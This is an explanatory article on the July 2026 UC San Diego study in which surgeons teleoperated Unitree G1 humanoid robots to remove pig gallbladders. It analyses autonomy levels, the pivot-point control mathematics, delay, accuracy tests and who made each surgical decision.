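# Teleoperation and autonomy in the July 2026 humanoid robot surgeries on pigs

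## The operation, the robots and the degrees of surgical autonomy

In July 2026, surgeons and engineers at the University of California San Diego reported that they had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs using Unitree G1s, a small and fairly cheap commercial model of humanoid robot. A surgeon teleoperated the robot from a console by moving a pair of hand controllers, and the robot's arms moved the surgical instruments to match. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja et al., 2026) describes the system and both operations. The study appeared in the 8 July issue of Nature, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*.

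Engineers call this kind of control teleoperation. The robot reproduces the hand movements a person makes at a console, so the person chooses every action. Autonomy means the robot's software chooses an action, its timing or its path without a person commanding that movement. Some software always connects a surgeon's hand to a robot's joints, so one question about the pig operations is how much that software decided. Another is whether operations like these can teach a robot to act alone.

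### How surgeons remove a gallbladder

The gallbladder is a pouch under the liver that stores bile. A short tube called the cystic duct connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. The cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon has to seal and cut the cystic duct and artery and leave the main bile duct intact. In the laparoscopic version, standard for about three decades, the surgeon works through small holes in the abdomen, which the team has inflated with gas, and watches video from a camera inside.

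The operation starts with the trocars, usually four tubes placed through the abdominal wall for the camera and instruments. *Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Versus Open Cholecystectomy in Acute Cholecystitis* gives a typical layout for the three placed after the first, with two 5 mm tubes a few fingerbreadths below the ribs and a 12 mm tube high up near the midline. Next comes retraction. One grasper pulls the top of the gallbladder towards the patient's right shoulder and another pulls its lower end, which stretches the tissue around the cystic duct to expose it. This is dull work, often done by an assistant, but the surgeon depends on it to see where to operate.

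The surgeon then dissects the hepatocystic triangle, a small area between the cystic duct, the main duct from the liver, and the liver's underside. According to *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, the triangle contains the cystic artery, a variable length of the artery to the right side of the liver, a lymph node and some fat. Inflammation can scar these tissues together. The surgeon strips away the fat and membrane to free the structures.

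Before cutting anything, the surgeon should reach the critical view of safety. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* lists three conditions for it: the triangle is clear of fatty tissue, the lowest third of the gallbladder's bed on the liver is exposed, and only two structures enter the gallbladder. These must be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The surgeon closes each with small clips and cuts between the clips, then peels the gallbladder off the liver with an electrically heated instrument, puts it in a bag and pulls it out through one of the holes.

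Most of the judgement comes before the first clip. The surgeon has to decide where to place the trocars, how far to dissect, whether the view is good enough, and whether to switch to open surgery. Once the surgeon has identified the cystic duct and artery, clipping and cutting them depends more on manual skill, because both are clearly visible and the order of steps hardly varies. Separating the gallbladder from the liver takes longer and requires a feel for depth, because cutting too deep makes the liver bleed and cutting too shallow tears the gallbladder and spills bile.

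Surgeons most fear mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct. A strong pull on the gallbladder can line up the two ducts so that they look like one tube. If the surgeon then clips and cuts the main duct, which drains the liver, bile backs up or leaks into the abdomen. The repair is often a major operation that joins the remaining duct to a loop of intestine.

Surgeons still make this error when operating with robots they control. Mukadam, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, cite an analysis of US Medicare patients in which major bile duct injuries occurred in 0.72% of robotic operations and 0.23% of ordinary laparoscopic ones. In later series covering several thousand robotic operations, the rate was between zero and 0.1%, and a pooled analysis of more than a million non-elective operations found no significant difference between the methods. Mukadam and colleagues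 think the comparison depends heavily on study design, which patients get the robot and how experienced the surgeons are, which seems right. A surgeon was in control in every case, so the injury rates probably reflect how well surgeons identify anatomy more than how well the machines perform.

The critical view does not guarantee safety either. According to *When Critical View of Safety Fails*, surgeons apply it inconsistently, experienced surgeons take more shortcuts than novices, and there is no strong evidence that it is better than other ways of checking the anatomy. It still appeals to anyone who wants to automate the operation, because it turns a judgement into three things that can be checked on camera. But "clear of fatty tissue" has no numerical threshold, and a surgeon decides when the tissue is clear enough.

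### The pivot point and the console

A laparoscopic instrument is a long thin rod with a tool such as a gripper or scissors at its end. It has to turn about the spot where it passes through the abdominal wall, because any sideways push there strains the wall. This spot is called the pivot point, or remote centre of motion. The rod can move in four ways: tilting left and right, tilting up and down, sliding in and out, and spinning about its own length. Pivoting also reverses the surgeon's movements and changes their size, as a lever does. If 10 cm of the rod is outside the wall and 20 cm is inside, moving the handle 1 mm to the left moves the tip 2 mm to the right.

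The tip can therefore reach a roughly cone-shaped region below the hole. Liang and colleagues cite design studies in which a cone 60 to 90 degrees wide is enough for most laparoscopic work when the target is 10 to 20 cm from the hole.

A surgeon using hand-held instruments relies on skill to keep the pivot point still. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot, which dominates this kind of surgery, does it mechanically. Staff line up each arm with its trocar beforehand, and the arm's linkage then lets the instrument turn only about that point. A humanoid's arm has no such linkage, so its control software has to calculate arm positions that keep the pivot point still.

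In outline, a surgeon teleoperating a da Vinci sits at the console, looks into a 3D view from the camera and grips two handles. Many times a second, a computer reads the handles' position and orientation, shrinks the movement (motion scaling), filters out hand tremor, calculates the joint angles that would put the instrument tip in the matching place, and drives the motors to those angles. A small wrist near the tip lets the instrument bend in ways a straight rod can't. With a foot pedal, the surgeon can disconnect the handles, bring both hands back to a comfortable position and reconnect without moving the instruments.

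The software performs many calculations but makes no decisions about the patient's tissue. The instruments stop moving when the surgeon's hands do. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* therefore classes the da Vinci as a device with which the surgeon controls every movement.

### Policies and imitation learning

In current research, a robot that acts without a surgeon directing its movements is usually controlled by a policy, a trained model that takes in camera images and the robot's state (its joint angles, for instance) and outputs the robot's next movements. The policy runs repeatedly, with new images each time, so it can correct the movements if the tissue shifts or the gripper misses.

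Imitation learning is one way to train a policy. People perform a task many times while a computer records the images and the matching movements. Each recorded performance is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the policy until its output for a recorded image is close to what the person did next. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error towards a numerical reward, mostly in simulation, where errors can't harm a patient. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies of learned surgical skills published up to March 2026. Most of the evidence came from simulation, and the review found no report of a reinforcement-learning policy operating by itself inside a living person. It also notes that large sets of expert recordings are scarce in surgery,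 which is the main reason a teleoperated operation is interesting as a source of data.

### The scale from 0 to 5

Most of the field now uses some version of the scale that Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Medical robotics*. They had noticed that medical robots, unlike self-driving cars, had no defined levels of automation. The examples below are theirs except at level 3. Their example there was an artificial leg, so the surgical one comes from Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*.

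| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the person's commands | A teleoperated robot, with or without motion scaling |
| 1, robot assistance | The person has continuous control and the robot guides or restrains | A software barrier that keeps a tool out of a forbidden region |
| 2, task autonomy | The person starts a task and the robot carries it out | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go and the robot sews it |
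| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan and the person chooses or approves it | TSolution One, which plans the shaping of a bone for an artificial joint and then mills it while the surgeon watches |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no person | A robot able to do everything a general surgeon does |

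The biggest change is between levels 1 and 2, where the surgeon's control goes from continuous to occasional. From level 2 up, the levels differ mainly in who makes the plan and who selects it. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists the four functions that an international technical report uses to make these distinctions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring the result. With TSolution One, the software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the cutter. In a da Vinci gallbladder removal, the surgeon does everything except physically move the instrument.

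Lee and colleagues used a version of the scale to classify surgical robots on the US market. They screened 37,981 records from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. None was higher. The level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. None performs a task similar to dissecting around a bile duct. One researcher did the screening, partly from manufacturers' websites, so one or two borderline devices could reasonably be assigned a different level.

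Nobody seems to have published a newer count. Shahid and colleagues still relied on this one in August 2026, as did *The robotic PIANO*, a review of surgeon-controlled robotics, in October. Since that count, MedTech Dive has reported FDA clearances for Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus in December 2025, and BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026) has reported the authorization of the Ottava system in July 2026. All three are soft-tissue robots that a surgeon steers from a console, so they would most likely add to level 1 without changing the overall distribution.

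### Level 0 or level 1?

Authors disagree about which level of autonomy plain teleoperation belongs to. Yang and colleagues put it at level 0, even with motion scaling, reasoning that the output is still the movement the surgeon wanted. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for surgery without a robot and count teleoperation and tremor filtering as level 1. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) also put teleoperation at level 1 in *Surgery 4.0*, and an American society of laparoscopic surgeons has built Lee's version into *SAGES tool for assessing robotic surgery systems (STARSS)*, so level 1 currently seems to be the more common classification.

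This affects how to read the 86% figure. Under Lee's definitions, a robot can be at level 1 even if its software chooses nothing, and many of those 42 robots would be at level 0 on the original scale. The humanoid in San Diego is also at level 0 or 1, depending on which definitions are used, and at either level a surgeon is in continuous control.

The disagreement extends to higher levels of autonomy. Lee and colleagues place robots that mill bone to an approved plan at level 3, while Gumbs and colleagues place them at level 4, emphasizing that the machine does the cutting. According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 because it considers no cleared system to have any autonomy. That position may be shifting. In *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that the agency was planning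 a two-day public workshop on how to evaluate surgical robots with autonomous or remote capabilities.

### Movement, task, step, operation

A level of autonomy describes how authority is split between person and machine, but it indicates little about how much of the operation the machine performs. The two are often confused in claims about "autonomous surgery".

The smallest useful unit of a gallbladder removal is a single movement, such as carrying a clip to the cystic duct. A task combines several movements, such as bringing up the clip, fitting it around the duct, closing it and withdrawing the instrument. A step is a whole stage of the procedure, such as clipping and cutting both the duct and the artery, and requires many tasks in the right order. The operation covers everything from inserting the first trocar to removing the bag that holds the gallbladder, including the decision to stop.

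A robot needs more abilities to perform larger parts of an operation autonomously. It only needs to reach its target to complete a movement. For a task, it must also be able to detect, for example, that a clip has slipped and try again, and for a step, it must select the next action. For a whole operation, it would have to assess whether the anatomy is safe to cut and handle unexpected bleeding. *The robotic PIANO* similarly argues that experiments in which robots have stitched tissue under supervision do not establish that a machine could manage an operation or a patient.

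Full automation may not be a sensible goal. In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that there is little need to automate a complete procedure and that the hardest parts should be automated first. Michael Yip, a senior author on the pig study, also co-wrote this paper. Their example is removing a clot from an artery in the brain, where software could thread the catheter through the vessels while local staff do the easier job of getting into the artery. Gallbladder removal fits that advice badly because its hardest part is recognising the anatomy, while the parts that look easiest to automate, such as holding the camera or closing a clip, are already simple for surgeons.

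## How the surgeon's hand movements reached the instruments

In the San Diego operations, a series of calculations converted the surgeon's hand movements into movements of a robot hand holding a surgical tool made for people to use. The team had most of these calculations working by October 2025, when *LapSurgie* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) described surgeons and novices using a G1 to move rubber rings in a training box. The pig operations used the same method with small changes.

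### From the console to the instrument

The team used the two hand controllers from the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the da Vinci robot with control software that laboratories can program. A foot pedal disconnected the controllers, as on the da Vinci. The surgeon wore a headset that showed the 3D image from the camera in the abdomen.

Suppose the surgeon moves one hand 10 mm to the left with the controllers connected. The humanoid's software first scales the movement. At a ratio of 2:1, for example, the instrument tip should move 5 mm to the left. The da Vinci also scales movements, and its ratio can range from 1:1 to 5:1, according to *Robotic Surgery in Urology*. A computer then calculates how the humanoid has to hold the instrument for the tip to reach its new position, and sends commands over a network to the robot, whose arm joints turn to match.

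The humanoid holds an ArtiSential forceps, a commercial hand-held instrument. Unlike a da Vinci, which uses motors to bend the tips of its instruments, the forceps has no motors. Darwich, Abuassi and colleagues (2022) describe how this type of instrument works in *Early experience with the ARTISENTIAL® articulated instruments in laparoscopic low anterior resection*, which reports on their use of it in 17 operations for rectal cancer. Pulleys and cables run from the handle down an 8 mm shaft to a tip with two joints. When the user bends the handle up, down or sideways, the cables bend the tip to match.

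People find such instruments hard to use. *Surgeon-Powered Robotics in Thoracic Surgery* points out that the tip follows the surgeon's wrist in the same direction, but larger arm movements send it the opposite way because of the pivot. The user has to handle both at once, whereas on the humanoid the software does so. When the surgeon at the console moves a hand left, the tip moves left.

The engineers built a mount that attaches the instrument to the robot's hand and lets the handle bend. They added only one motor, a small servo whose fingers fit into the instrument's finger holes to open and close the jaws. The surgeon's grip on the controller sets the commanded jaw angle, from 0 to 45 degrees in the 2026 system and 0 to 60 in LapSurgie. The robot's arm and wrist produce every other movement of the tip by moving the handle.

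### Keeping the pivot point by calculation

The G1's arm lacks the da Vinci's linkage, so it can move the handle anywhere within reach, including to places where the shaft would push sideways on the abdominal wall. The software therefore needs the pivot point's location and must allow only movements that keep the shaft passing through it.

The robot finds the trocars with the camera in its head. Before the operation, the team attaches boards to the trocars, each printed with ArUco markers, which are square black and white patterns that software can recognise. The software uses a marker's true size to calculate its distance from how large it looks and its tilt from how distorted its corners are, which gives the position of each trocar relative to the robot. In the pigs, breathing and slight drift of the robot's base kept moving the real pivot point relative to the robot, so the team smoothed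 the estimate over time and paused to recalibrate when the drift grew large.

Other robots also use software to maintain the pivot. Lee and colleagues list a "digital fulcrum point" among the features of Senhance, a surgical robot that the FDA first cleared in 2017. The research robot in *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (2026) maintains its pivot by splitting each intended tip movement into two parts. It slides the instrument in or out for the part along the shaft and rotates it about the pivot for the part across the shaft. The humanoid's task is harder because a bending handle sits between its wrist and the shaft, so the software must also work out the shaft's direction.

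The humanoid's reach also depends on where the pivot sits relative to its body. Liang and colleagues modelled the dVRK's reach as a cone-shaped region 100 degrees wide and 20 cm deep, with a volume of 5,985 cubic centimetres. The humanoid came close to this for some trocar positions, but its reach shrank when the pivot was nearer its torso. The researchers put the G1's arm span at about 450 mm, against 1.6 to 1.8 m for an adult, and concluded that surgeons would have to adapt the standard trocar positions to the robot.

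### From the handle to the tip

The calculation is easiest to follow forward, from the robot's arm to the instrument tip. Engineers call the combination of a position and an orientation a "pose."

1. The software calculates the pose of the robot's wrist from the angles of the arm joints. The mount is rigid, so this also gives the pose of the part of the handle that the robot holds.
2. The handle has two joints a short, measured distance apart. The shaft starts at the second joint and has to pass through the pivot. These conditions fix where the second joint is.
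3. The shaft is straight, so the tip lies on the line from the second joint through the pivot.
4. The software calculates the two angles by which the handle is bent relative to the shaft, one for each direction of bending.
5. The tip bends by twice those angles.

If *a* is the distance from the second handle joint to the pivot, and *L* is the distance from that joint to the tip, the third step is:

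tip = joint + (*L* / *a*) × (pivot − joint)

With a 30 cm shaft and 10 cm of it outside the body, *L*/*a* is 3, so the tip is three times as far from the joint as the pivot is, in the same direction. The factor of two in the last step (*k* = 2) comes from the gearing inside the instrument, so bending the handle by 20 degrees bends the tip by 40. The handle can bend about 45 degrees each way, so the tip can reach about 90, which fits the right-angled grip that Darwich and colleagues describe using deep in the pelvis.

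During an operation, the software has to solve the reverse problem. The surgeon's hand specifies the tip's pose, and the software needs the handle's. It searches for the answer by trial and correction. It takes a guess at the handle's pose, calculates where the tip would be by the steps above, and measures how far this is from the pose the surgeon asked for. It then adjusts the guess to make the total mismatch smaller, and repeats. The mismatch is a sum of squares:

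(*w*₁ × position error)² + (orientation error)² + (*w*₂ × excess bend in direction 1)² + (*w*₂ × excess bend in direction 2)²

The excess bend is how far beyond 45 degrees the handle would have to go, and is zero within that limit. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each kind of error counts. If the surgeon asks for a pose the instrument can't reach, the search still returns the compromise with the smallest total.

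This is a least-squares problem. The software solves it with a trust-region algorithm, which limits each adjustment to a range where its local approximation of the problem is reliable. Once the software has the handle's pose, it applies a fixed offset to get the pose of the robot's wrist, then calculates the angles of the arm joints.

In the example above, the surgeon moved one hand 1 cm to the left to move the tip 5 mm to the left. With 10 cm of shaft outside the pivot and 20 cm inside, the second handle joint has to move 2.5 mm to the right, which tilts the shaft by about 1.4 degrees. To keep the jaws pointing the same way, the tip has to bend back by 1.4 degrees, so the robot also has to bend the handle by 0.7 degrees. The surgeon doesn't need to know about these adjustments.

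### How a small error grows

The same lever that turns a small handle movement into a larger tip movement also enlarges errors. If the software's estimate of the pivot is 1 mm too far to one side, the formula multiplies that error by *L*/*a*. With 10 cm of a 30 cm shaft outside the body, the tip ends up 3 mm from where it should be.

The surgeon can see the tip and correct its position, so a constant 3 mm error would hardly matter. But the ratio changes as the instrument slides, and the error changes with it. With 15 cm of shaft outside, the same mistake causes an error of 2 mm. If the surgeon then pushes the instrument 5 cm deeper in what should be a straight line, the tip also moves 1 mm sideways.

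Errors in angle are worse. If the estimated direction of the shaft is wrong by 1 degree, a tip 20 cm past the pivot is off by about 3.5 mm. A 1-degree error in a handle angle also becomes 2 degrees at the jaws. Liang and colleagues found the system highly sensitive to errors in locating the trocar, especially errors in its orientation.

### The delay

Liang and colleagues measured the delay by filming the system at 120 frames per second. The robot's hand moved about 156 ms after the operator's. The control loop on the computer took about 24 ms, including 11 ms to solve for the robot's position. The other 130 ms or so presumably comes from the network, the robot's motor control and the arm, so a faster solver would help only a little. The 156 ms doesn't include the time the camera image takes to reach the surgeon's headset.

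Liang and colleagues compare their figure with 150 ms, below which delay in surgical robots is generally considered desirable. They cite *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability* (Ichihara and Miura, 2025), in which eight students with no surgical experience stitched a simulated bowel in virtual reality, with delays from 0 to 300 ms. Beyond 150 ms, changes in brain activity suggested that the students noticed the loss of control, but their stitching had already become less accurate between 0 and 100 ms. So 150 ms seems to be about when people notice a delay, and shorter delays can still make their work less accurate.

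A larger experiment found a stricter limit. Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, tested 34 people, from medical students to senior robotic surgeons, on a platform that moved back and forth 12 times a minute, roughly as breathing moves the organs. A ring-moving task took 40.7 seconds with no added delay, 51.2 at 100 ms and 58.7 at 150 ms. They concluded that up to 100 ms may be acceptable. Their delay figures include communication and video but not the robot's mechanical delay. The humanoid's 156 ms is mostly mechanical delay, before any long-distance connection is added.

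Nankaku and colleagues also describe the first remote operation on a person, a gallbladder removal in 2001. The surgeons were in New York and the patient was in Strasbourg, with an average communication delay of about 155 ms. The humanoid has about the same delay without a transatlantic connection. The 2001 operation succeeded, so a delay of this size doesn't rule out removing a gallbladder, but it makes fast movements harder, and surgeons tend to compensate by slowing down.

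### Lines and circles

Liang and colleagues tested accuracy by commanding the tip to trace straight lines 100 mm long and circles 80 mm across, three times each, while motion capture tracked a reflective marker on the tip. On the lines, the tip strayed by an average of 1.30 mm (root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight). On the circles, its distance from the centre was off by 10.40 mm, although it stayed within about 1.23 mm of a plane. For comparison, they cite an accuracy of around 1 mm for clinical robots after calibration.

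A 10 mm error is very large on a circle with a 40 mm radius. In a gallbladder removal, the cystic duct and the main bile duct can be less than 10 mm apart.

The gap between the two results partly reflects how the team scored them. For the lines, the software fitted the best straight line to each recorded path and measured the path's distance from it. A straight path would therefore score well even if it was in the wrong place, at the wrong angle or too short, and the recorded lines were only about 94 mm long, 6% too short. For the circles, the team fixed the radius at its commanded value, so a circle of the wrong size or shape scored badly. The circle is the stricter test and probably gives a better idea of the errors in the calculation. If the circles were also 6% too small, they would be off by only 2.4 mm, so most of their error must have another cause.

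Liang and colleagues mainly blame their model of the instrument. The manufacturer doesn't publish the dimensions of the ArtiSential, so the engineers measured the lengths and offsets by hand. The lever enlarged the errors in these measurements and in detecting the markers. Better measurements should therefore help a lot, as should an instrument with published dimensions, which they recommend. The delay is likely to be harder to fix.

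Purpose-built surgical robots also have positioning errors. Cui, Cartucho and colleagues (2022), in *Caveats on the first-generation da Vinci Research Kit*, report differences of up to 1.02 mm between the instrument tip's actual position and the position the kit's software calculates. The kit's sensors are next to the motors, far from the joints they are supposed to measure, and the cables in between stretch and wear. The instrument's shaft also bends a little and has some play in its tube. The newer da Vinci Xi is more accurate, with an average error below a millimetre, according to *Comparing the accuracy of the da Vinci Xi and da Vinci Si* (2020).

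A surgeon can operate with a robot that draws bad circles because the surgeon watches the robot's tip and keeps correcting it, usually without thinking about it. A teleoperated robot has to reproduce changes in hand position faithfully, but its estimate of where its tip is doesn't have to be exact. Automation does need absolute accuracy, so errors in that estimate become a problem when a policy takes over from the surgeon.

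### Rings and pegs

Liang and colleagues ran two studies in training boxes to find out how much these errors matter in use. Each participant used the humanoid, an established surgical robot and hand-held instruments in random order, after about five minutes of practice on each. The training boxes held the pivot point still, so neither study tested how the software handles a moving abdominal wall.

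In the ring transfer, 12 novices and 6 surgeons picked up a rubber ring with one instrument, passed it to the other instrument and put it on the opposite peg of a small board. They then did the same with a second ring. The established robot was the dVRK. Participants received penalty points for mistakes, from 2 for a failed pick-up to 5 for dropping a ring.

Thirteen surgeons, 8 junior and 5 senior, performed the peg transfer, a standard test for surgeons in training. They moved six small objects across a board and back, handing each from one instrument to the other. The team counted drops, collisions and failed pick-ups. The established robot was a da Vinci Xi, a current clinical model.

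| Task | System | Average time | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring transfer | Hand-held instruments | 64 s | 7.03 penalty points |
| Ring transfer | Humanoid | 75 s | 4.53 penalty points |
| Ring transfer | dVRK | 43 s | 4.59 penalty points |
| Peg transfer | Hand-held instruments | 878 s | 17.4 mistakes |
| Peg transfer | Humanoid | 560 s | 6.25 mistakes |
| Peg transfer | da Vinci Xi | 118 s | 1.33 mistakes |

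On the ring task, error scores were similar with the humanoid and the dVRK, but the humanoid was much slower. The six surgeons had lower error scores with the humanoid (2.61 points) than with the dVRK (3.77), though six people are too few to conclude much from the difference.

The scores were equal, but participants made different mistakes with each system. With the humanoid, they dropped about four times as many rings as with the dVRK, stretched three times as many on the pegs and failed more pick-ups. With the dVRK, they had more than twice as many collisions. Each collision carried a 3-point penalty, and collisions accounted for most of the points lost with the dVRK. If the penalty had been 1 point, the dVRK would have scored clearly better. It's hard to say which weighting is right for surgery, where bumping into a peg might correspond to anything from a harmless touch to a torn liver.

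The novices' averages in this study match to the second decimal those that Liang and colleagues had already published in the LapSurgie study, which had 12 novices and 2 surgeons. The later paper seems to have reused the novices' results and added surgeons, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

On the peg task, surgeons took nearly five times as long with the humanoid as with the Xi and made nearly five times as many mistakes. The gap was somewhat smaller for senior surgeons, who averaged 273 seconds with the humanoid and 78 with the Xi. The averages can be correct only if the team counted 12 people for each robot and 11 for the hand-held instruments, so each average leaves out one or two of the 13 people.

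Liang and colleagues also give a combined score out of 100, with 85 for the humanoid and 98 for the Xi, which makes the two look closer than they were. The scale runs from the best to the worst result in the whole study, and some attempts took so long that the difference between two and nine minutes covers little of it. The usual formula for this test is 300 minus the time in seconds minus 10 points per mistake, which gives averages of about 170 for the Xi and −320 for the humanoid. The team understandably replaced this formula because so many attempts went over the 300-second limit.

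The humanoid beat the hand-held instruments on the peg test in both time and mistakes. However, participants in the hand-held trials used the same kind of bending instrument as the robot, which LapSurgie describes as very difficult to use without extensive training, and they had five minutes to practise. They averaged almost 15 minutes on a test with a five-minute limit, which suggests that they were struggling with the tool. The result therefore shows that the software makes an awkward instrument much easier to use, but not that surgeons do better with the humanoid than with the straight instruments they use every day.

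### "Just as precise"?

In the UC San Diego release, Shanglei Liu, a senior author who teleoperated the robot, says a procedure performed with a humanoid is "just as precise" as one performed with a surgical robot. The ring transfer offers some support for this in comparison with the dVRK, which laboratories build from retired first-generation da Vincis, but the humanoid did much worse than the current da Vinci. In bench tests, its error on circles was 10 mm, compared with around 1 mm for clinical robots. In the team's survey, the only surgeon who rated the console after the pig operations gave its fidelity of motion 3 out of 5.

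The team's own measurements show that "just as precise" is wrong as a statement about the robot, but Liu may have meant the result of the operation. That's plausible, because a good surgeon can dissect accurately with an inaccurate robot by going slowly and correcting what the camera shows. The two pig operations can't establish it, though, since the team performed no da Vinci operations for comparison. Correcting for the robot also takes effort. In the peg transfer, the five senior surgeons rated the mental demand at 5.4 out of 10 with the humanoid and 2.0 with the Xi.

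### What the software worked out by itself

While the surgeon operated, the software calculated the following without anyone specifying the answer:

- the position of each pivot point, from the markers and the smoothing over time
- the tip pose that matched the surgeon's scaled hand movement
- the handle pose that would produce this tip pose
- the angles of the robot's arm joints
- the angle of the servo that opened and closed the jaws

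Much of this process is automated. A surgeon using the ArtiSential by hand has to solve most of these problems by feel, which the peg transfer task suggests is hard.

The control software made no surgical decisions, because its calculations didn't involve the pig's anatomy. It searched for the handle pose that minimised the distance from the pose the surgeon asked for, plus a penalty for overbending the handle. The calculation had no term for the cystic duct, bleeding or how hard the tissue was being pulled. The picture from inside the abdomen went to the surgeon's headset, and the software didn't use it to choose movements. Given the same hand movements and the same pivot, the software would have sent the arm to the same positions in a training box.

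The four functions that *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists lead to the same answer. The software generated and selected a way to position the arm, but the surgeon had already chosen where the instrument's tip should go and when. The surgeon also watched what happened to the tissue.

The software came closest to making a choice at the limits of the instrument. If the surgeon asked for a pose that would bend the handle too far, the solver gave up some accuracy in position or angle, and the tip could end up somewhere the surgeon hadn't intended. Even then, the trade-off depended on weights engineers had set in advance, and the surgeon could see the result and move again.

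## Who decided what in the two pig operations

People made every surgical decision in both operations. A surgeon at the console chose each movement of the humanoid's instruments, an assistant beside the pig worked the camera and held tissue out of the way, and the surgical team placed the clips by hand. Liang and colleagues do not describe using a policy or other learned model to decide where to cut, what to grasp or when to stop.

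The team operated in UC San Diego's surgical simulation centre, which has fully equipped operating rooms. The same senior surgeon sat at the console in both operations. The bedside assistant was either another senior surgeon or a clinical fellow (a qualified doctor in specialist training), and a veterinarian kept the pigs under anaesthesia. The table shows the division of work that Liang and colleagues report.

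| Step | Who chose what to do | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the trocars | Senior surgeons and fellows | The same people, by hand |
| Locating the trocars | The team, which attached the printed markers | The robot's head camera and software |
| Positioning the robot | Surgeons and engineers together | The team, in several rounds of adjustment |
| Moving and cleaning the camera | Bedside assistant | The assistant, by hand; a second humanoid held the camera briefly in the first operation |
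| Retraction | Bedside assistant | The assistant, by hand; the second humanoid also did this briefly |
| Dissecting the hepatocystic triangle | Console surgeon | The humanoid, reproducing the surgeon's movements |
| Judging the critical view of safety | Console surgeon, presumably | The surgeon, from the camera image |
| Clipping the cystic duct and closing the artery | Surgical team | A person with a hand-held instrument |
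| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | Console surgeon | The humanoid, reproducing the surgeon's movements |
| Pausing | Surgeon or team | The robot held the instruments still |
| Recalibrating | Surgeons and engineers | The team moved the robot, and the software located the trocars again |
| Switching to ordinary surgery | Surgical team, using criteria set in advance | Not needed |

It's unclear who steered the second humanoid.

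### Setting up

The surgeons placed three 5 mm trocars and one 12 mm trocar in the usual layout for a robotic gallbladder removal. The team then brought the humanoid to the bedside and lined it up with the trocars. The bench tests had suggested adapting the trocar positions to the robot's short arms, but the team seems to have adjusted the robot instead, which may be one reason they had to keep repositioning it.

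Where the robot stands determines what the surgeon can reach. In San Diego, engineers helped choose the position. A hospital would need someone on its own staff who could do the same.

The robot wore a harness as a precaution, although Liang and colleagues say the system could work without one. The team put gloves over the robot's arms for sterility. They acknowledge that this does not meet the requirements for human surgery, because commercial humanoids have no parts that can be steam-sterilised.

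### Clips by hand

The console surgeon used the humanoid to dissect the hepatocystic triangle until the critical view was clear. No available clip applier fitted the robot, so the team withdrew one of its arms, leaving the rest in place, and used hand-held instruments to clip the cystic duct and close off the cystic artery. The console surgeon then used the robot to peel the gallbladder off the liver.

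The robot took no part in the most consequential step. In 2025, a Johns Hopkins system performed that step autonomously on organs outside the body.

Liang and colleagues write that both operations were "completed robotically". That's fair if it means the team never had to abandon the robot, but a reader could easily take it to mean the robot did everything.

The missing clip applier is also awkward because a humanoid's main attraction is supposed to be that it can use tools made for people, and a clip applier is a very ordinary one. In practice, each instrument needs a mount, measured dimensions and its own control model. The Chinese technology site DoNews makes a similar point in *人形机器人做手术上《Nature》，临床成熟度拿了2.5分* (2026), based on an interview with the study's first author, Zekai Liang. Surgeons who worked with the system also asked for better compatibility with standard laparoscopic instruments.

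### The timings

Liang and colleagues timed four stages of each operation and counted the interruptions. A "deployment" means recalibrating the robot or moving it relative to the trocars.

| Measure | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the robot to starting dissection | 4:31 | 2:12 |
| Starting dissection to critical view of safety | 15:42 | 6:19 |
| Critical view of safety to last clip | 4:04 | 3:19 |
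| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | 31:58 | 23:08 |
| Sum of these four stages | 56:15 | 34:58 |
| Active console time, as reported | 56:15 | 31:59 |
| Robot deployments | 8 | 4 |
| Major pauses (over 3 minutes) | 2 | 3 |
| Minor pauses (under 1 minute) | 7 | 4 |

Active console time is supposed to cover only the periods when the surgeon was moving instruments through the humanoid. But the total reported for the first operation equals the sum of all four stages, so it includes about four minutes of clipping by hand.

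The four stages of the second operation add up to 34:58, which is 2:59 more than the reported total. Without clipping, they add up to 31:39, which is 20 seconds less than reported. The most likely explanation is that the team left out clipping this time and 31:39 was misprinted as 31:59. Leaving clipping out of both operations gives 52:11 and 31:39, so the second was still much shorter, by 39% rather than the 43% implied by the reported totals.

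The second operation was faster at every stage. Dissection up to the critical view took 60% less time and freeing the gallbladder 28% less, but clipping by hand took only 18% less. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the surgeon was getting used to the robot, but an easier second pig could also produce it, and two animals aren't enough to tell.

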